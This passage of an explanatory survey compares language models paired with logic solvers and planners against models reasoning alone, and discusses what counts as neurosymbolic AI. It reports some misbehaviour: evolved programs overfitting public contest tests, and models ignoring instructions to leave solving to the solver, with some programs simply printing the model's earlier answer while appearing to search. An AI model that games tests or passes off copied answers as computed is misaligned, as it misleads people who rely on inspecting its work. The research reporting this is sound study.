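Exact arithmetic doesn't help when the evaluator tests too few cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from ten programming-contest tasks on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the tasks they were scored on. On one task, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose during the run while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 on the same task.

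## General-purpose models that use code and solvers

Most everyday work lacks the automatic score that program evolution relies on. Logic puzzles and planning problems fall between everyday work and the tasks that suit program evolution. They have formal languages, but ordinary language models can also answer them directly. Freelance projects and software maintenance are further from the tasks that suit program evolution, because no formal language covers the whole job.

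### How a translation goes wrong

In the usual hybrid system for puzzles and planning, a language model translates the text into logical conditions, and a solver, such as the widely used Z3, searches for values that satisfy all of them. If the translation is correct, the answer will be too, however many combinations the solver has to rule out.

A puzzle adapted from *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) seats Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from left to right:

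```
Ann sits somewhere to the left of Bob.    A < B
Cy is not in chair 1.                     C ≠ 1
Bob is not in chair 2.                    B ≠ 2
```

With the extra condition that nobody shares a chair, the solver returns the only solution, which is Ann, Cy, Bob. A small slip in the translation changes the result:

| Mistake in the translation | What the solver returns |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the clue about Bob | Two seatings |
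| Reads "somewhere to the left" as "directly to the left" | No seating |
| Writes C ≠ 2 instead of B ≠ 2 | One seating: Ann, Bob, Cy |

When a problem should have exactly one solution, a harness can check how many the solver returns and prompt the model to try again if there are two or none. But if the model swaps a name, the solver returns a single wrong answer, which this check can't detect.

Language models often write conditions incorrectly. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) examined 80 examples by hand in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* and found that incorrect conditions caused most semantic errors, including 95% of Qwen3's. One program used a start time as an end time.

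Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, helped establish this pipeline when plain models were much weaker at deduction. LINC translated text into first-order logic for a theorem prover, while Logic-LM used several kinds of solver and sent their error messages back to the model. *SymbolLKG* (2026) lists Logic-LM at 43% on a set of law-school admission questions, compared with 35% for a model that reasons step by step. On PrOntoQA, a set of simple made-up deductions, Logic-LM scored lower, at 83% against 99%. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of three solvers in which translation quality varied substantially with the solver.

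### Hybrids and plain models of the same size

*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) claims that hybrids consistently outperform plain language models of comparable size. It mainly presents a chip design for hybrid systems, and it supports the claim with charts of accuracy on complex reasoning, mathematics and question answering.

Several groups have run a more direct test, comparing the same model with and without a solver. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (Ramírez and Alvarez, 2026) compared one solver-assisted answer with a vote among five unassisted ones. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) and *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) used ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house, owns which pet and so on. *End-to-end PDDL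 Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had models write planning problems in PDDL, a language for describing actions, a starting state and a goal, and passed the result to a planner. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested legal reasoning.

| Model | Task | Alone | With a solver | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordering puzzles | 70.0% | 98.3% | Ramírez and Alvarez |
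| GPT-4o | ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 71.7% | He and Wang |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | ZebraLogic | 70.9% | 95.0% | Skaisgiris and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | PlanBench, four planning tasks | 76.6% | 91.6% | La Malfa and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | PlanBench, four planning tasks | 27.8% | 97.5% | La Malfa and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | PlanBench, four planning tasks | 97.6% | 97.8% | La Malfa and colleagues |
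| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hard Sokoban puzzles | 78% | 20% | La Malfa and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | Legal reasoning | 68.4% | 45.3% | *Know Your Limits* |
| GPT-4o | EntailmentBank, science statements | 81.8% | 27.4% | He and Wang |

Solvers do not consistently improve results. They help most when the text states every condition, the answer takes a lot of search, and the model searches poorly on its own. A small model can also fail to translate the problem into a form the solver can use. When Ramírez and Alvarez used conditions that apply to whole groups of items, Phi-4-mini often wrote the conditions incorrectly, and Qwen3-4B did better answering directly.

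Some of the largest gains also depend on weak baselines. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited plain models to 4,096 tokens per puzzle, which constrains a model that has to reason to the answer more than one that only translates clues. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B scored 35.5% alone, about half the score of the version that reasons less, probably because it ran out of tokens. GPT-5.4 scored only 27.8%, while the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 76.6%, so GPT-5.4 may have run with its reasoning switched off or set very low.

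Zunjare and Hsiao (2026), in *NeuroProlog*, trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs in the logic language Prolog. The best model scored 88.3% on the test set GSM8K. This result is little evidence for or against the claim in *REASON*, because the comparison models without this training also wrote Prolog. In He and Wang's tests, GPT-4o scored 94.6% on GSM8K without a solver. The repair loop in *NeuroProlog* also responds to wrong answers, which it can detect only if it has the correct ones.

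### Solvers against current reasoning models

Skaisgiris and colleagues found that Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model, scored 97.9% on ZebraLogic with a solver. The best model without a solver on the official leaderboard in June 2026 was o3-mini, with 91.7%, but it dates from January 2025, so the comparison is with an old model. Skaisgiris and colleagues also made a harder set with up to eight houses and ten properties. On that set, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of the puzzles with the solver and none without it, because every attempt without it hit a limit of about 30,000 tokens before giving an answer. They tested no frontier model on the harder set.

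Stronger reasoning models often do better when they answer directly than when they write a program. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on a logic puzzle and three kinds of scheduling problem. Answering directly beat writing a program in 15 or 16 of the 24 pairings of model and task (the paper gives both counts), even though models writing programs could revise their code up to five times. The programs were also less reliable on problems with more conditions, although a solver should handle the extra search. In 10 of 12 pairings, they were less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most conditions as on the fifth with the fewest.

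Reasoning models often solve a problem before they write the program meant to solve it. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues told three such models to translate problems into programs and leave the solving to the programs. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the model did some of the solving in its reasoning anyway, and it usually reached a complete answer. Among the complete answers that could be checked, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only 2% wrong, which left little for a solver to correct. Qwen3.8-27B got 11% wrong and GPT-OSS-120B 13%. These figures exclude attempts without a complete answer, which may have been the harder ones.

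Language models have also become competitive with classical planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested both on 360 new PDDL problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, solved 245, while GPT-3.5 solved none. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 when given 30 minutes per problem. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names in the problems, Gemini still solved 231.

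Gemini and the planner, Scorpion Maidu, are good at different problems. In a domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems and the planner solved 23. In one about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the planner 31. The better results from each of the eight domains add up to 279 solved problems. Since a validator can check any plan, a system that ran both and kept whichever plan passed would solve at least that many.

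Solvers still need less computation. The classical planners used a single processor core and often finished in seconds, and they still lead at finding the shortest plan. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA without a solver. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were also nearly perfect when they used Z3, and needed about a fifth of the computing power of DeepSeek-R1. Z3 took less than half a second per problem. Exact reasoning isn't always this fast, though. In the six hybrids that Wan and colleagues profiled, the symbolic and probabilistic parts took between 35% and 64% of the running time.

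### When the text leaves rules unstated

The two worst results for solvers on written text, EntailmentBank and the legal test, have a similar cause. If a text says that plants absorb carbon dioxide from the air, readers know that the air then contains less of it, but Prolog can't draw that conclusion unless someone writes the rule down. He and Wang found that models often leave out such rules when they translate the text.

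In *Know Your Limits*, the Z3 solver often returned "neutral" because the translated text did not contain enough information to decide. When DeepSeek judged the same kind of logical translation instead of Z3, it scored 64.2%, close to its 68.4% on the original text. So most of the loss came from the solver's strictness, not the translation. A lawyer might prefer a system that uses only what the text states, but such a system will score lower on tests that require readers to fill in missing information.

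Solvers do much better in law when the rules are already formalized and the model only has to supply the facts of a case. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on legal questions that take two to four chained steps, and on similar tasks in mathematics. The system gained up to 35 percentage points over plain reasoning and document search, and most of the improvement came from the solver.

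A solver can't detect when the model has misread a contract, so Li, Qiu and colleagues had a model check each premise against the source. On one set of contracts, this check removed a quarter of DeepSeek's wrong answers that a comparison of two separate runs had missed, but the system also left more questions unanswered.

### Freelance projects and software maintenance

General language models running as agents, with access to files and a command line, lead on freelance and software maintenance tasks such as drawing a floor plan, animating an advert or fixing a bug that spans a dozen files. No hybrid with a fixed symbolic core, meaning a solver or small language that every answer must pass through, seems to have achieved a competitive score on such work.

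This is weak evidence about how well such a hybrid could do, since few people have tried to build one. Still, coverage would be a serious obstacle. A solver can check that a delivery schedule keeps within drivers' working hours, but no existing formal language can express a request to make an advert feel warmer. A fixed core would leave most of the job to the network. An agent can instead choose a tool for each part of the job, such as a solver for the schedule and drawing software for the advert.

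It is hard to say how much of an agent's performance comes from running code. Scientific American reported that Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, rose from 25.4% to 38.6% when it could use tools. Those tools included web search as well as code, so the 13-point gain can't be attributed to code alone. In software maintenance, running code is almost essential because the agent needs to check whether the project's tests still pass.

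### What counts as neurosymbolic?

Whether these agents are a success for neurosymbolic AI depends on how the term is defined. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says they are in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Code, whose control program includes an IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He also counts AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and Code Interpreter, a feature that lets a model run the code it writes.

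By this definition, neurosymbolic systems lead in nearly every field, apart from contests that models entered without tools. Marcus is right that Anthropic did not leave control of its agent to a neural network. But this kind of control code contains no knowledge of the user's task, and Brilliantov and colleagues found no reliable gain from using elaborate harnesses with frontier models. Marcus therefore credits symbolic design with results that may be due much more to the model.

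In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus also argues that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms, citing their failures on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Models have improved since those tests. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of their Hanoi problems alone and 91% with a planner. Marcus's point still holds for this puzzle, because a few lines of code solve every case.

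A broader definition of program search includes models that use no tools. ARC Prize (2024) grouped o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with AlphaProof as systems that go beyond pure deep learning by using program search. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, describes a chain of thought as a program in natural language. If that is right, almost every leading system since late 2024 uses program search, and hardly any end-to-end models remain to compare with hybrids. The description also uses the word "program" loosely, since only a neural network can carry out the steps, and it may not follow them exactly.

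Two natural-language systems achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 math olympiad. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes from these results that formal systems such as Lean are "tools we learn how to use" rather than the core of intelligence, according to The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*. On that view, a general model that writes Lean is a success for neural networks. The olympiad results only partly support this view, because another system, Aristotle, solved just as many of the problems in Lean.

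Marcus, Knoop and Lampinen would agree on how many problems the Lean agent h1 solved, but its score can't settle which approach deserves the credit. Marcus could count it as a hybrid, Knoop as program search, and Lampinen as a neural network that has learned to use a tool.

### What people can inspect

Someone who wants to check a system's reasoning needs to know which parts run exactly as written, and whether the answer depends on them.

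| System | What people can read | What they can rerun | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | The problem, the rules and the search | Everything | Nothing, though a long search is hard to follow |
| Model that translates for a solver | The conditions and the answer | The solver's work | Why the model wrote those conditions |
| Coding agent | Its programs, commands and their output | The programs | Why it ran them, and any judgement it made without code |
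| Reasoning model without tools | Its written reasoning, if the developer releases it | Nothing exactly | Whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer |

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues used open models because outside users of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini can see at most a summary of the models' written reasoning.

A solver pipeline can also be less transparent than it looks. In the same study, 9% of the 1,791 programs that ran had taken at least part of the answer from the model's earlier reasoning, and 47 simply printed that answer. Testing the output does not reveal this copying when the answer is right. When the model's earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the programs that did their own search.

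Hiding the problem's details from the model prevents most of this. The researchers replaced names, times and places with labels, so the model might read that Person1 is free from T1 to T2, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The amount of solving in the model's reasoning fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. They tested this only on scheduling problems, where the values are much easier to separate from the rest of the text than they would be in a contract.
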